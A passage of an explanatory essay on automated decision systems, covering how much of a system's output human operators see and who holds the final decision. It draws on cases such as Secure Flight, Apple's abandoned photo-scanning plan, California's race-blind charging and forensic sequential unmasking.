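# Information minimisation and the human final decision in automated decision systems

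## How an automated decision reaches a person

An automated decision system is software that turns data about a case into an output meant to guide or make a decision. Banks use such systems to estimate whether a borrower will repay a loan, police forces to estimate whether a suspect will reoffend, and immigration authorities to sort visa applications. Usually a person is involved between the output and its effect. In the legal analysis *When Is a Decision Automated?*, Palmiotto (2024) reports some form of human involvement in most of the systems that Derya Ozkul found in a survey of European migration and asylum authorities. The operator is the person who receives the output and makes, approves or reviews the decision. The decision subject is the person the decision affects.

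Designers of automated decision systems must decide how much of the output the operator should see and whether the operator or the system should make the final decision. These questions are easy to confuse because an operator who sees only a score has little basis for disputing it, so the system may in effect make the decision even when the operator formally has the final say.

### From data to action

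Consider a hypothetical benefits office that screens housing claims for fraud. For each claim, the office gathers data from the form, tax records and an address history. A statistical model compares these data with past claims whose outcomes the office knows, and makes a prediction. The prediction is expressed as a score, a number that gives the system's estimate for the case, here a 60% probability of fraud. The system then produces an output. The office may have set a threshold, the score above which the system flags a case or treats it differently. If the threshold is 5%, the output for this claim may be a flag, a yes/no signal that the claim has passed the threshold. A fraud officer's screen may show all, part or none of the output. The officer or the system makes the decision, and the office acts on it by paying the claim, refusing it or opening an investigation.

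The 60% is a reliable probability only if the system is well calibrated, meaning that about 60% of cases scored 60% turn out positive, and likewise for every other score. A poorly calibrated system may still rank claims in the right order, but an officer who reads its 60% as six chances in ten will misjudge how likely a positive outcome is.

Engineers have long treated each stage of this path as something that can be automated separately. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, distinguish four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. Each can run anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic. How much information an officer sees can therefore vary independently of whether she has the right to decide. One office could show its officer only a flag and still require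 her signature before refusing any claim. Another could show its officer the score, the reasons and the whole file, while the system stops the payment automatically.

An older scale by Sheridan and Verplank mainly grades how the right to decide is divided between human and computer. In the revised version on PetroWiki, a petroleum engineering reference site, the computer at step five chooses an action and performs it if the human approves. At step six it performs the action unless the human disapproves. The officer's screen could be identical at both steps, but if she does nothing, the computer acts only at step six. In an office with a backlog, this difference could decide many claims.

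*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) reports a flight-simulator experiment in which twelve professional pilots had to track, monitor and engage targets. Under full automation, the computer located and identified the target and released the weapon. Under partial automation, it still located and identified the target, but the pilot controlled the release. The pilots always tracked by hand, and their tracking was worst when they also did all the targeting themselves. Tracking error also differed between the two automated conditions, so who released the weapon affected how pilots performed at a separate task. The sample is small, however, and tracking error does not measure whether the pilots made better decisions about the weapon.

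Members of the public draw a similar line. Many respondents in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) wanted AI to do large parts of a task but leave them the consequential decisions or the final approval. They were more willing to delegate routine work entirely, and 76.8% of responses about scheduling appointments described autonomous execution. However, these people were delegating their own errands, which is quite different from accepting a benefits office's automated refusal.

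### What the operator may see

The table sets out the possible displays from least to most, using the imaginary claim.

| What the system passes on | What the fraud officer sees |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The claim arrives in the ordinary queue, with no sign of a score |
| A flag | "Flagged for review" |
| A colour band | Red, on a scale of green, amber and red |
| A score | 60% |
| A score with reasons | 60%, with a note that the declared rent exceeds the declared income |
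| The full file | The score and reasons, plus the form, the tax records and the address history |

Coarsening, or moving up the table, means replacing a fine-grained score with a few bands or a yes/no signal. Information minimisation is the broader policy of showing the operator no more than a stated purpose requires. An office following this policy may coarsen the score, or it may leave the score alone and withhold the tax records.

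Real systems do not always follow the order of the table. "Nothing" means that the system shows the officer nothing, though she may still have the claimant's papers. An office can also supply the papers and a flag without a score. The display may change while the operator works on the case. *From Evidence to Decision*, a 2024 study of AI-assisted decision-making, describes workflows in which people make a provisional decision before any recommendation appears, and others in which they see the recommendation only on request.

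Several public authorities have used systems that show only a few broad categories. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor's briefing *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), Durham Constabulary in England introduced its Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) in 2017 to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Poland's employment service put job seekers into one of three categories between 2014 and 2019. The UK Home Office used three risk levels for visa applicants. It also gave couples whose marriages might be shams a red or green rating, as Palmiotto recounts, and a rating with only two values conveys no more than a flag does.

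A recommendation can accompany any of these displays or appear alone. The EU's AI Act lists recommendations and predictions as distinct outputs. A prediction, such as a score of 60%, leaves the officer to compare the harm of refusing an honest claimant with the cost of paying a dishonest one. If the screen also shows "refuse", someone has already made that comparison, probably when the office set its rules, and the officer may never learn how.

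### Where the case changes hands

A handoff is the point where the system passes a case to a person to decide. Offices can place it in three positions.

A person may decide every case. In the EU's Visa Information System, software assesses the risk an applicant poses, and a caseworker processes every application by hand. The UK's visa tool also left each decision to an official, and the Home Office defended it as "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". But the risk level determined how closely officials looked at an application, and Palmiotto notes that applicants of certain nationalities waited longer and were more likely to be refused. The Home Office agreed to end the tool's use in August 2020, before a court could hear the challenge to it. Binns and Veale argue in *Is That Your Final Decision?* that in a process with several stages it can be unclear where the decision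 is made, and that an early automated step may rule out some outcomes even if a person is involved later.

Alternatively, the system may settle most cases itself and refer to a person only those it cannot settle reliably, a technique computer scientists call learning to defer. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a classifier, which predicts the outcome, together with a rejector, which determines whether the classifier or a human expert handles the case. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) extends this to a choice among several experts. Training assigns one loss to the classifier's errors and another to each expert's errors, and aims to minimise the expected loss.

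In a hypothetical example, a classifier that calls claims with a calibrated fraud score of 60% fraudulent will be wrong about four in ten of them. An officer who errs on only two in ten should get these claims, provided that both kinds of error are equally harmful and her time is disregarded. If the classifier calls claims scored at 0.1% honest, it will be wrong about one in a thousand, so handing them to her would prevent almost no errors. Under this rule, uncertainty justifies a handoff only if the officer is better than the classifier at the cases she receives.

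Many deployed systems have no mechanism for deferring to a person when they are uncertain. The EDPS warns that such a system may register high uncertainty and still carry on. It gives the example of a welfare system that finds income records that conflict with the declared income, and says the software should alert an operator and, where necessary, transfer control.

The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) uses a cruder trigger. It will screen visitors who do not need a visa against databases, a watchlist and a set of risk indicators. If nothing matches, the system will issue the authorisation automatically; any match, or "hit", will send the application to a national office. *Regulation (EU) 2018/1240* (European Parliament and Council, 2018) gives staff there access to the application file as well as the hits. They may never decide automatically on the basis of a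 risk-indicator hit, and must assess the risk individually and record their justification. For hits from two of the database checks, however, the regulation obliges them to refuse, so a person handles the application but has no choice about the outcome. ETIAS is not yet operating. Donmez (2026), in *EU again pushes back ETIAS travel authorization scheme, with launch date uncertain*, reported in August that the system was taking no applications, and in mid-October Corry (2026), in *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites*, still had no confirmed launch date.

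Finally, a person may become involved only after a complaint. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) permits significant decisions without human involvement where a contract requires them, legislation authorises them or the decision subject has expressly consented. Safeguards then apply. *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, guidance from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, says these may include a right to obtain human intervention. An operator who reviews only complaints sees an unrepresentative selection of errors, because fraudsters whom the system wrongly paid will not complain, while claimants whom it wrongly refused may do so if they know that software made the decision and have the time to contest it.

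Each arrangement relies on an operator being able to override the system, meaning to decide against its output. Polish employment advisers had the formal authority to override the profiling software, but the EDPS describes heavy workloads, unclear guidelines and local managers who in some instances discouraged or even prohibited overrides. Even when nothing stops them, operators may fail to override because of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without checking it enough. In one experiment that the EDPS cites, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system, and their accuracy fell significantly where the suggestion was wrong, whatever their level of experience. This is why the test in EU law is whether human involvement is meaningful, which requires a person with the authority, competence and information to change the outcome.

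### What a flag tells the operator

The benefits office receives 10,000 claims, of which 100 are fraudulent. Its system catches 90% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The system raises 585 flags, and 90 of them, about 15%, are right. Many people expect a figure nearer 90%, because they confuse the share of frauds that the system flags with the share of flags that are frauds. The figure is low mainly because of the base rate, the proportion of real cases in the whole population. Honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces far more flags than the frauds do. If 1,000 of the 10,000 claims were fraudulent, the officer would see the same message on the screen,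 but the system would raise 900 correct flags and 450 false ones, so two flags in three would be right.

EU law requires the automated screening of air passengers' records for signs of terrorism and serious crime. According to *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court*, by the digital rights network EDRi, the Court of Justice noted that five out of six people identified by this screening were false matches. European Law Blog's *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive* explains that a person must review every match individually. The Court considered that false matches could make the scheme disproportionate, but Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the Court did not say how many would be too many.

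If the fraud officer knows the base rate and the error rates, she can infer that a flagged claim is about fifteen times as likely to be fraudulent as one picked at random, but is still probably honest. Without those figures, she can infer neither. Even with them, she can't tell how far the score lies above the threshold, which record raised it, or whether the claim is one of the 90 fraudulent ones or the 495 honest ones. All the flags look alike, so without other evidence she has no grounds for treating them differently. Paying every flagged claim would make the screening pointless, and refusing every one would deny 495 honest people their benefit.

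A calibrated score could separate some of these claims. Suppose that 100 of the flagged claims score 60% and the other 485 score about 6%. The first group then contains 60 frauds and the second 30, so the officer knows where to start. This difference isn't visible from the flag alone, although experiments have to establish whether operators use the score well. The officer could also investigate the file, but that can burden the decision subject. A high-risk rating from the Home Office's marriage tool could bring interviews, house visits and a delay of up to seventy days before anyone had established that a marriage was a sham.

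The American television series *Person of Interest* (2011–2016) shows an extreme form of the sparse display. A surveillance machine predicts violent crimes, but its builder, Harold Finch, receives only the social security number of someone who will be involved. He and his colleagues must find out whether that person is the perpetrator or the victim. The number is useful only because they investigate before they act, and they have far more time for each case than an officer with 585 flags.

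### Four positions

Two of the main positions concern what the operator sees and two concern who should make the final decision, so a person can consistently hold one from each pair. Some argue that an operator should see only what the task requires, because further detail exposes the decision subject and may distort the operator's judgement. Others reply that operators should see the evidence, because nobody can correct an output without seeing what it rests on. On the final decision, some hold that a person with real power to change the outcome should make, and answer for, any decision that seriously affects someone. Others would let the system decide where it makes fewer or less harmful errors than the people who would overrule it, because giving those people the final say makes decisions worse.

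## The privacy case for showing operators less

Some people with access to sensitive records will misuse them. A benefits officer could look up a neighbour's income, sell an address to a debt collector or pass a politician's file to a journalist. Rules against this deter her only if she expects to be caught, but she can't leak a record she has never seen.

The risk of misuse grows with the number of people who can open the files. Suppose 200 officers can open every file, and each has a 1% chance of misusing this access in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. If only five officers can open the files and the other 195 see just a flag, the chance falls to about 5%. The numbers in this example are invented, but it shows why an office with trustworthy staff might still want to restrict what most of them see.

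A narrow output also makes it harder to put the system to a new use. A screen full of tax records and old addresses would be as useful to an immigration officer or a private detective as to a fraud officer, without any change to the software. If the screen shows only "Flagged for review", someone who wants other information has to change the system, which usually takes a deliberate decision and the cooperation of several people. This argument would apply even if irrelevant details could not bias operators, so it is separate from the case for hiding a person's race or rank.

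### Data minimisation and need-to-know

European law contains a version of this argument in the GDPR's principle of data minimisation. Under Article 5, personal data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of the processing. The same article forbids organisations to collect data for one purpose and then process them in a way incompatible with it, a principle called purpose limitation. Article 25 extends minimisation to the accessibility of data, so an office that holds tax records lawfully may still break the law by showing them to too many staff.

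How much an operator may see therefore depends on her task. An officer who sorts claims into queues may need only a flag, but one who decides whether to refuse a claim needs enough information to judge it. The GDPR requires data to be adequate as well as limited, so an office cannot use it to justify asking her to decide from a flag alone.

The need-to-know rule comes from military and intelligence work. To read a secret file, an official must have a security clearance and also need the file for her duties. The rule applies between colleagues of equal rank as well as between ranks. The textbook *Security Engineering* describes the aim as often being to stop information flowing "across", between departments. The same problem arises in hospitals.

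Data minimisation protects the person the data describe, whereas need-to-know mainly protects the organisation that holds the secret. Both can justify showing the operator the same limited information. But when the system flags someone by mistake, that person may want the operator to see the evidence, while the organisation may still want to hide it.

### Secure Flight

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screens passengers at US airports. Before it issued the rule *Secure Flight Program* (2008), airlines checked their passengers against two parts of the federal terrorist watch list: the No Fly List, of people who may not board, and the Selectee List, of people who must undergo extra screening. Congress had ordered the government in 2004 to take over this work. Under the rule, an airline sends passenger data to the TSA and receives an instruction in return.

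About 72 hours before departure, the airline sends each passenger's full name, date of birth and gender. It adds the itinerary and, if it has them, passport details and the number the government gives people who have been through its complaints procedure. Software compares these data with the watch list and with a list of people the TSA has previously distinguished from those on it. For the vast majority of passengers the software finds no match, and the airline may issue a boarding pass.

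If the software finds an exact or reasonably similar match, the airline must not issue a boarding pass. A TSA analyst then reviews the case if the data are sufficient, and may search classified and unclassified terrorist, law enforcement and intelligence databases. If she concludes that the passenger is not the listed person, the TSA lifts the block. If she thinks he may be, the TSA asks the Terrorist Screening Center, which maintains the list, to confirm the match. If the question cannot be settled from the data, the passenger must show an identity document at the airport. The airline sends the extra details to the TSA and may have to describe him by telephone.

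The airline receives one of three results: issue an ordinary boarding pass, issue one marked for enhanced screening, or issue none. The result does not include the matching record or the reason for the government's suspicion. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Use of watch list matching results by covered aircraft operators* (2008) allows airlines to use the results only to process passengers as the rule prescribes and for other security purposes, not for commercial purposes.

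This works fairly well because the TSA asks an analyst, not the check-in agent, to judge whether the match is right, and the analyst may see a great deal of information. Secure Flight is therefore good evidence that people can carry out someone else's decision with very little information, but it is no evidence that they can make the decision with so little.

### Selective revelation

An analyst searching for unknown terrorists can't work from three fixed results, because nobody knows in advance which records will matter. In 2002 the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) created Total Information Awareness, a programme to find signs of terrorism in large collections of data, including commercial transactions. The row that followed led Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, to appoint a Technology and Privacy Advisory Committee in February 2003, according to the committee's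 report, TAPAC.

One answer to the critics was selective revelation, under which an analyst begins with anonymous data and sees more only as the grounds for suspicion grow. According to *Medical Informatics*, a page on the website of the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney, Robert Popp of DARPA described the idea publicly in response to privacy concerns. Sweeney (2005), in *Privacy-Preserving Surveillance using Selective Revelation*, explained how to build such a system:

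1. List the algorithms known to be useful for the search.
2. Anonymise the data in a way that allows a proof of anonymity. One method is k-anonymity, which makes each record indistinguishable from at least k − 1 others.
3. Prove that the algorithms still work on the anonymised data.
4. Establish what laws, regulations and working practices allow at each level of identifiability.
5. Determine at what point in an investigation the algorithms need more identifiable data.

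The analyst normally works with anonymous data. If the algorithm detects unusual activity, the system releases records without names or other explicit identifiers, though someone might still work out whom they describe. As the evidence mounts, the system releases more identifiable data, and eventually names. Sweeney modelled this on the American search warrant, for which police must persuade a judge that they have probable cause, but replaced the judge with software that applies preset rules. The software can vary how anonymous the released data are, whereas a judge normally just grants or refuses access.

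In Sweeney's example from public health, hospitals, doctors and laboratories sent medical data to an agency watching for an unusual number of respiratory cases, a possible sign of a biological attack. She reports that a detection algorithm from the Centers for Disease Control worked as well on the anonymised data as it had without privacy protection. If the agency found something unusual, it received more detail, and if an outbreak appeared to be under way, it received fully identified data under public health law.

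This result may not apply as well to terrorism. An agency can detect an outbreak from a rise in the number of sick people, without knowing who they are. A plot may involve only a few people, and its signs may lie in the connection between one person's purchases, journeys and telephone calls. To connect them, the system must recognise the same person in several databases, which makes anonymity harder to preserve.

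DARPA funded a 42-month, $3.5 million contract at the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) to develop the technology, according to InternetNews' *DARPA Funds TIA Privacy Study*. PARC planned a "privacy appliance", which InformationWeek's *Putting Controls On Fed's Automated Intelligence Gathering* describes as a way to make it harder for government users to obtain names, addresses and social security numbers. But Congress stopped funding Total Information Awareness later in 2003, so the programme never tested selective revelation in a working counter-terrorism system.

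In the benefits office, if staged access lets the officer open only flagged files, 9,415 of the 10,000 files stay closed. Of the 585 that open, 495 belong to honest claimants. Staged access therefore greatly reduces the number of innocent people an operator can examine, but when fraud or terrorism is rare, most of the people it exposes will still be innocent.

### Apple's plan to detect abuse images

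In August 2021 Apple announced a system to search for known images of child sexual abuse among photos that people uploaded to iCloud, its online storage service. The system would have hidden even the number of suspicious photos until it reached a threshold. *Security Threat Model Review of Apple's Child Safety Features* (Apple, 2021) describes the design.

Each iPhone would have held an encrypted list of perceptual hashes. A perceptual hash is a short code computed from an image so that a resized or cropped copy gives the same code. Before uploading a photo, the phone would compute the photo's hash with the NeuralHash algorithm and compare it with the list. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children Technology Summary* describes how private set intersection would hide the result from the phone and its owner. The phone would encrypt the result and a visual copy of the photo, such as a low-resolution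 version, in a "safety voucher" and upload it with the photo.

Apple could open the vouchers only if the account passed a threshold, initially 30 matches. In the standard form of this method, called threshold secret sharing, the key is the point where a curve crosses the vertical axis, and each matching photo supplies one other point on the curve. The curve has degree 29, so 30 points determine it, just as two points determine a straight line. Someone with 29 points knows nothing about the key, because every possible key lies on some such curve through those points. The phone would also upload some dummy vouchers so that Apple could not count an account's matches below the threshold.

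Above the threshold, Apple could open only the vouchers for the matching photos. It would check the copies against the list with a second, independent hash, then pass them to a human reviewer. If the reviewer confirmed that they showed child abuse, she would disable the account and report the user to a child safety organisation (in the United States, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children).

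Apple claimed that the chance of wrongly flagging any given account was below one in a trillion. In its tests, NeuralHash produced three false matches among 100 million photos that were not abuse images, and none among a separate set of about 500,000 pornographic images of adults. To be cautious, Apple assumed a higher error rate of one photo in a million. It described this margin as two orders of magnitude, although the assumed rate is only about 33 times the measured one.

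A false match rate of one in a million photos would still cause many errors in a system without a threshold. Someone with 10,000 photos would have about a 1% chance of at least one false match, so among 100 million such people, about a million would have one. If false matches occur independently, a threshold of 30 would make such errors very rare. A library of five million photos would contain five false matches on average, and the chance that it contained 30 would be well below one in a trillion.

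The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that false matches are independent. Someone who takes 40 nearly identical pictures of the same scene may get 40 false matches if she gets one. Open Privacy, a Canadian research group, objected that Apple had disclosed almost nothing about its test photos and that NeuralHash might not treat all kinds of images alike. An attacker could also deliberately make harmless pictures that match the list. The security blog Educated Guesswork notes that the attacker would first need the NeuralHash algorithm, which Apple had not published, but might be able to extract it from Apple's software. Apple's claim that outsiders could verify the system depended on outsiders being able to extract it too. Apple relied on the second hash and the human reviewer to stop these false matches.

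Public criticism focused more on what the database might contain than on false matches. MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021) reported that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and some security researchers feared that governments might abuse the system for mass surveillance. A government might, for instance, press Apple to add political images, and the cryptography could not prevent this. Bellare emphasised in *Technical Assessment of CSAM Detection*, which Apple published, that a photo outside the database "remains invisible to the system". This protects a family's holiday pictures, but it does not protect a dissident if someone has added her poster to the database.

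To answer this objection, Apple had planned to include a hash only if child safety organisations in at least two separate jurisdictions had supplied it, so that no single government could add one. Auditors could check that Apple had combined the lists correctly. If a political image still got through, the reviewer would see that it did not show child abuse and would not report the user. A government would therefore have to corrupt two organisations and the reviewers. Although this system went furthest in hiding data, its final safeguard was a person who could see the evidence.

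Despite these assurances, Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. In August 2023 Erik Neuenschwander, its director of user privacy and child safety, explained why in a letter to the Heat Initiative, a child safety campaign. He wrote that scanning everyone's stored photos would create new openings for data thieves, and that searching for one kind of content could lead to bulk surveillance for other kinds. Apple now agreed with much of what its critics had argued two years earlier.

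### The owner, the list and the wrongly flagged

A sparse screen limits what the operator can see, but the organisation that owns the system still holds the data. Secure Flight is the clearest example. Its rule describes it as a counter-terrorism measure, but between January 2025 and February 2026 the TSA gave Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) records on more than 31,000 travellers for possible immigration enforcement. More than 800 arrests followed, according to internal ICE data reported in Reuters' *ICE arrested more than 800 people after tips from US airport security* (2026), which does not say how many took place in airports. The airlines' legal duty to use screening results only for security did not prevent this, because the TSA already had the passengers' data.

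The TSA disputed that this amounted to handing over data. Its acting head, Ha Nguyen McNeill, told a House committee in January 2026 that "we don't send the information to ICE", and that the TSA helped ICE to check against information. In July, American Oversight (2026), a watchdog group, released an agreement between the two agencies, obtained through a lawsuit. The agencies had signed it in May 2025, citing the Secure Flight rule as the legal basis for the TSA's part and agreeing that ICE would store what it received in its own repository. This is hard to reconcile with McNeill's testimony. But the appendices listing the data are almost entirely redacted, so the public still doesn't know exactly what the TSA shares.

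The owner can also change the list or the threshold without the operator's screen showing the change. The Secure Flight rule allows the TSA to compare passengers on certain flights with the full terrorist watch list, or with intelligence and law enforcement databases, when it considers the risk higher. The airline would still receive one of the same three results. If the benefits office lowered its threshold from 5% to 2%, its fraud officer would receive more flags, but she could not tell from the screen whether the rule had changed or fraud had increased. An officer who saw the scores would notice that claims at 3% had begun to arrive.

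People whom the system wrongly flags fare worst. A check-in agent cannot clear a passenger who shares a terrorist's name, however obvious the mistake, and has to wait for the TSA. A fraud officer who sees only a flag is in a worse position than the agent if she has no better-informed colleague to refer the case to. Officials in the Dutch childcare benefits case had to review applications without knowing why the system had selected them. Privacy is a poor reason to withhold evidence from the only official who could clear an innocent person, particularly if that person would gladly let the official see it.

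### Logs, staged access and outside control

Supporters of restricted displays have proposed several remedies, of which audit logs are the cheapest. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, listed tamper-proof audit trails among the promising safeguards for counter-terrorism databases, along with anonymisation and access rules built into the software. Sweeney's logs would record who asked for what information, for what purpose, and which version of the data they received. Such records help to catch an officer who looks up her neighbour. They can also reveal that someone has lowered a threshold, if they cover changes to the settings and somebody independent of the owner reads them.

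Logs protect much less against a new use that the owner has approved. In the TSA's case, a perfect log would have recorded thousands of authorised transfers. The public learned of the written agreement through a lawsuit by American Oversight, more than a year after the agencies signed it.

Staged access is the best answer to the problem of wrongful flags. Secure Flight brings in an analyst who can search further databases, and Apple's reviewer would have looked at the pictures themselves. Most staff can then see very little, as long as someone with full access reviews the case before the flag does serious harm. Access should widen when more information is needed, not on suspicion alone, because an innocent person's file may contain nothing more suspicious than the original mistake. Staged access does not stop the owner from quietly changing the conditions for opening each stage.

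For that, someone other than the owner must control the list and the threshold, or at least be able to inspect them. Apple's requirement of two jurisdictions gave outsiders some control over the list. They had less control over the threshold. Apple promised to publish the number with each software version and to keep the estimated error rate at or below one in a trillion, but it reserved the right to change the number and would have estimated the error rate itself.

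The owner still holds the data, whatever screens, logs or thresholds it uses. Sweeney acknowledged that selective revelation "does nothing to thwart the collection processes" that create the databases. Apple's cryptography concealed only the results of the search, because in 2021 Apple already stored the photos on its servers and held the keys to them. An organisation can avoid this problem by not collecting the data or by deleting them soon after use. If it needs to keep them, the remaining safeguard is a law that limits what it may do with them. In 2026 Rashida Tlaib introduced a bill to bar the TSA from sharing passengers' personal information with ICE, with the support of more than two dozen House Democrats, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats target ICE, TSA data-sharing in new bill*. Without such a law, the agencies' data-sharing agreement stays in force until officials choose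 to end it, as Government Executive's *How TSA passenger screening became an immigration enforcement tool* (2026) reports, and both agencies belong to the same department.

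## Hiding what would bias the operator, and choosing the order

An office may also hide a fact because seeing it would make the operator's decision worse. Some facts should not affect the decision at all. A claimant's race has no bearing on entitlement to housing benefit, so a fraud officer doesn't need to know it. Other facts should count, but only after the officer has formed her own view. The system's score of 60% is evidence of fraud, and she would decide some claims wrongly without it. But if she sees the score before she opens the file, she may read every ambiguous document as a sign of guilt.

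The officer risks counting the score twice. A calibrated score of 60% means odds of three to two that the claim is fraudulent. Suppose that when she reads files without scores, she is three times as likely to doubt a fraudulent claim as an honest one. If she then doubts this claim, the odds rise to nine to two, a probability of about 82%. This holds only if her doubts come from the file and not from the score. If the score caused them, the probability is still 60%, but her supervisor will think that two separate checks agree.

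An office should therefore hide race from the operator for as long as it can, but should only delay showing the score. In practice, it may only be able to delay revealing race too, because the operator needs evidence that reveals it.

### Race-blind charging

An American prosecutor often decides whether to charge someone largely on the basis of a police report. In 2022 California passed a law, without a dissenting vote, to stop the suspect's race from influencing this decision. Since January 2025, section 741 of the state's Penal Code, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, has required prosecutors to review cases in two stages. The California Department of Justice's *Race-Blind Charging Guidelines* (2024) set out the procedure:

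1. Software, or staff who have no part in charging the case, remove the race, names and skin colour of suspects, victims and witnesses from the police report. They put labels such as "Person 1" in place of names, so that a reader can still tell who did what.
2. A prosecutor who does not know the hidden facts reads the redacted report and records whether the case should be charged. She does not choose the charges.
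3. The same prosecutor reads the original report and all the other evidence, and makes the ordinary charging decision.
4. If she has moved from charging to not charging, or the reverse, she records the reason. Anyone may ask to see the change and the explanation after sentencing or dismissal.

The prosecutor eventually learns the suspect's race because she needs to see photographs and videos, which nobody can usefully redact. The written explanation is meant to make her consider why she changed her mind.

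Offices may exclude some crimes from the blind stage, including homicides, sex crimes, domestic violence and fights caught on video. They may also exclude hate crimes, because race can be part of the offence and so should be considered.

The procedure comes from a pilot in a large district attorney's office. *Blind Justice* (Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues, 2021) evaluated the pilot, in which prosecutors did just over 400 blind reviews of felony cases. They eventually charged 57% of these cases, compared with 52% of cases without a blind review. After adjusting for differences between the cases and between prosecutors, the researchers found no significant effect on charging, overall or for any racial group. They had found little sign of racial bias in the office's earlier decisions, so there may have been nothing to correct. The sample was also too small to rule out a moderate effect,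 and prosecutors could skip the blind review.

The pilot shows more clearly how often prosecutors changed their minds:

| First decision, race hidden | Finally charged | Finally dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| Charge | 187 | 95 |
| Dismiss | 49 | 85 |

Prosecutors reversed 144 of 416 decisions, or about a third, mostly in the suspect's favour. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues suggest that prosecutors may have been harsher towards people without names, may have expected the full file to contain more incriminating evidence, or may have chosen "charge" when unsure, to avoid explaining a later change from dismissal to charge. The table cannot show whether race influenced any reversals, because prosecutors learned the suspect's race and saw the new evidence at the same time. Yolo County ran another pilot. Its district attorney, Jeff Reisig, said in Route Fifty's *County DA pilots race-blind charging algorithm*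 (2021) that his office had no evidence of people changing their minds once they learned the suspect's race, but the researchers had not yet released results from Yolo.

### How much race the redaction removes

The most widely used redaction software in California is bc2, which relies on a large language model. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood, 2026), written by bc2's developers, reports that prosecutors used it on at least 119,030 cases in 2025. Of the state's 58 counties, 29 said they used bc2, 17 used something else, five admitted they were not complying and seven did not reply. Hiding race from the prosecutor can involve sending the whole report to an outside party. San Bernardino County built its own system because, according to its District Attorney, sending reports to an outside academic institution did not appear to comply with data security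 laws.

Walia and colleagues tested bc2 on 1,067 police reports from across the United States. In 3.3% of them it left at least one name, mention of race or description of skin colour that the law requires it to remove. Prosecutors' offices had reported incomplete redaction in only 0.7% of reports. The test was strict, since one missed word in a long report counted as a failure, but prosecutors may also have overlooked some leaks or not reported them.

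Even a perfect redaction leaves clues. To measure them, the researchers asked a language model to rate the clues in 1,445 reports and used the ratings to predict whether the arrested person was white. They measured success by the chance of ranking a report about a non-white person above one about a white person from the same county, where 50% is guessing:

| Information available | Chance of ranking the pair correctly |
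|---|---|
| The original report | 82% |
| After the redaction the law requires | 70% |
| After bc2 also removes locations, hairstyles and eye colour | 63% |
| Only the alleged offence and other basic facts | 53% |

The last row is roughly the best that any redaction could achieve, because a prosecutor has to know what the suspect is accused of. The required redaction leaves a gap of 17 percentage points above this minimum, and bc2's extra redactions close about 43% of that gap. Addresses matter because many American neighbourhoods are racially segregated. An experienced prosecutor might guess better or worse than the model, so these figures do not measure what prosecutors infer.

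Removing every clue to race would also remove evidence. Walia and colleagues would keep a victim's words in African-American dialect, for example, because the prosecutor may need the exact quotation. They also raise the possibility that a prosecutor in a county where most suspects belong to one minority will imagine every unnamed suspect as a member of it, and so treat all suspects equally badly.

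A larger gap in the procedure is that the blind decision covers only whether to charge, not which charge to bring. A prosecutor who charges a Black suspect with robbery and a white suspect with theft for the same act has not changed her first decision in either case, so she has nothing to explain. In July 2026 a Yolo County judge found that Black murder defendants there had more often faced "special circumstance" allegations, which can lead to life without parole or the death penalty, than similar defendants of other races. According to Davis Vanguard's *Judge Finds Pattern of Racial Disparity in Yolo DA Charging Decisions* (2026), prosecutors made such allegations against six of 13 Black defendants (46%), 14 of 30 Hispanic defendants (47%) and five of 19 white defendants (26%). These cases date from 2012 to 2024, before the state requirement began, so the ruling does not test race-blind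 charging. But a blind review that settles only whether to charge would not have prevented the disparity, even in an office that chose to include homicides.

Redaction also cannot correct what happened before the report reached the prosecutor, as *Justice without Sight*, a critique of the law, argues. If police stop Black drivers more often, more of the reports will be about Black drivers, and a prosecutor who cannot see their race will not notice.

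Better evidence on the charging decision itself may soon come from a randomised trial. Its registration, *Blind Justice* (Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko, 2023), describes a plan to assign about 49,000 cases at five sites to either race-blind review or the usual procedure. The trial was designed mainly to test whether blind review narrows the gap in charging rates between Black or Hispanic people and everyone else, and also to measure whether prosecutors charge more people overall when they see no names. Walia and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that the trial had recently ended, but gave no results.

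### Sequential unmasking in forensic science

Forensic scientists worry about the order of information for a different reason. In 2004 the FBI wrongly linked Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, to a fingerprint on a bag of detonators connected with the Madrid train bombings. A computer search had returned 20 candidates, with Mayfield fourth, and his print was unusually similar to the one on the bag. The US Justice Department's inspector general later concluded that once the examiners had noticed the similarity, they began to see features in the Madrid print that were present only in Mayfield's.

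In 2015 the psychologist Itiel Dror and several colleagues proposed a remedy called linear sequential unmasking. The examiner first studies the mark from the crime scene on its own, and records its features and how confident she is about them. She then sees the suspect's print. She may revise her first analysis only within limits, and she must record each change, so she cannot work backwards from the suspect to the evidence without leaving a record.

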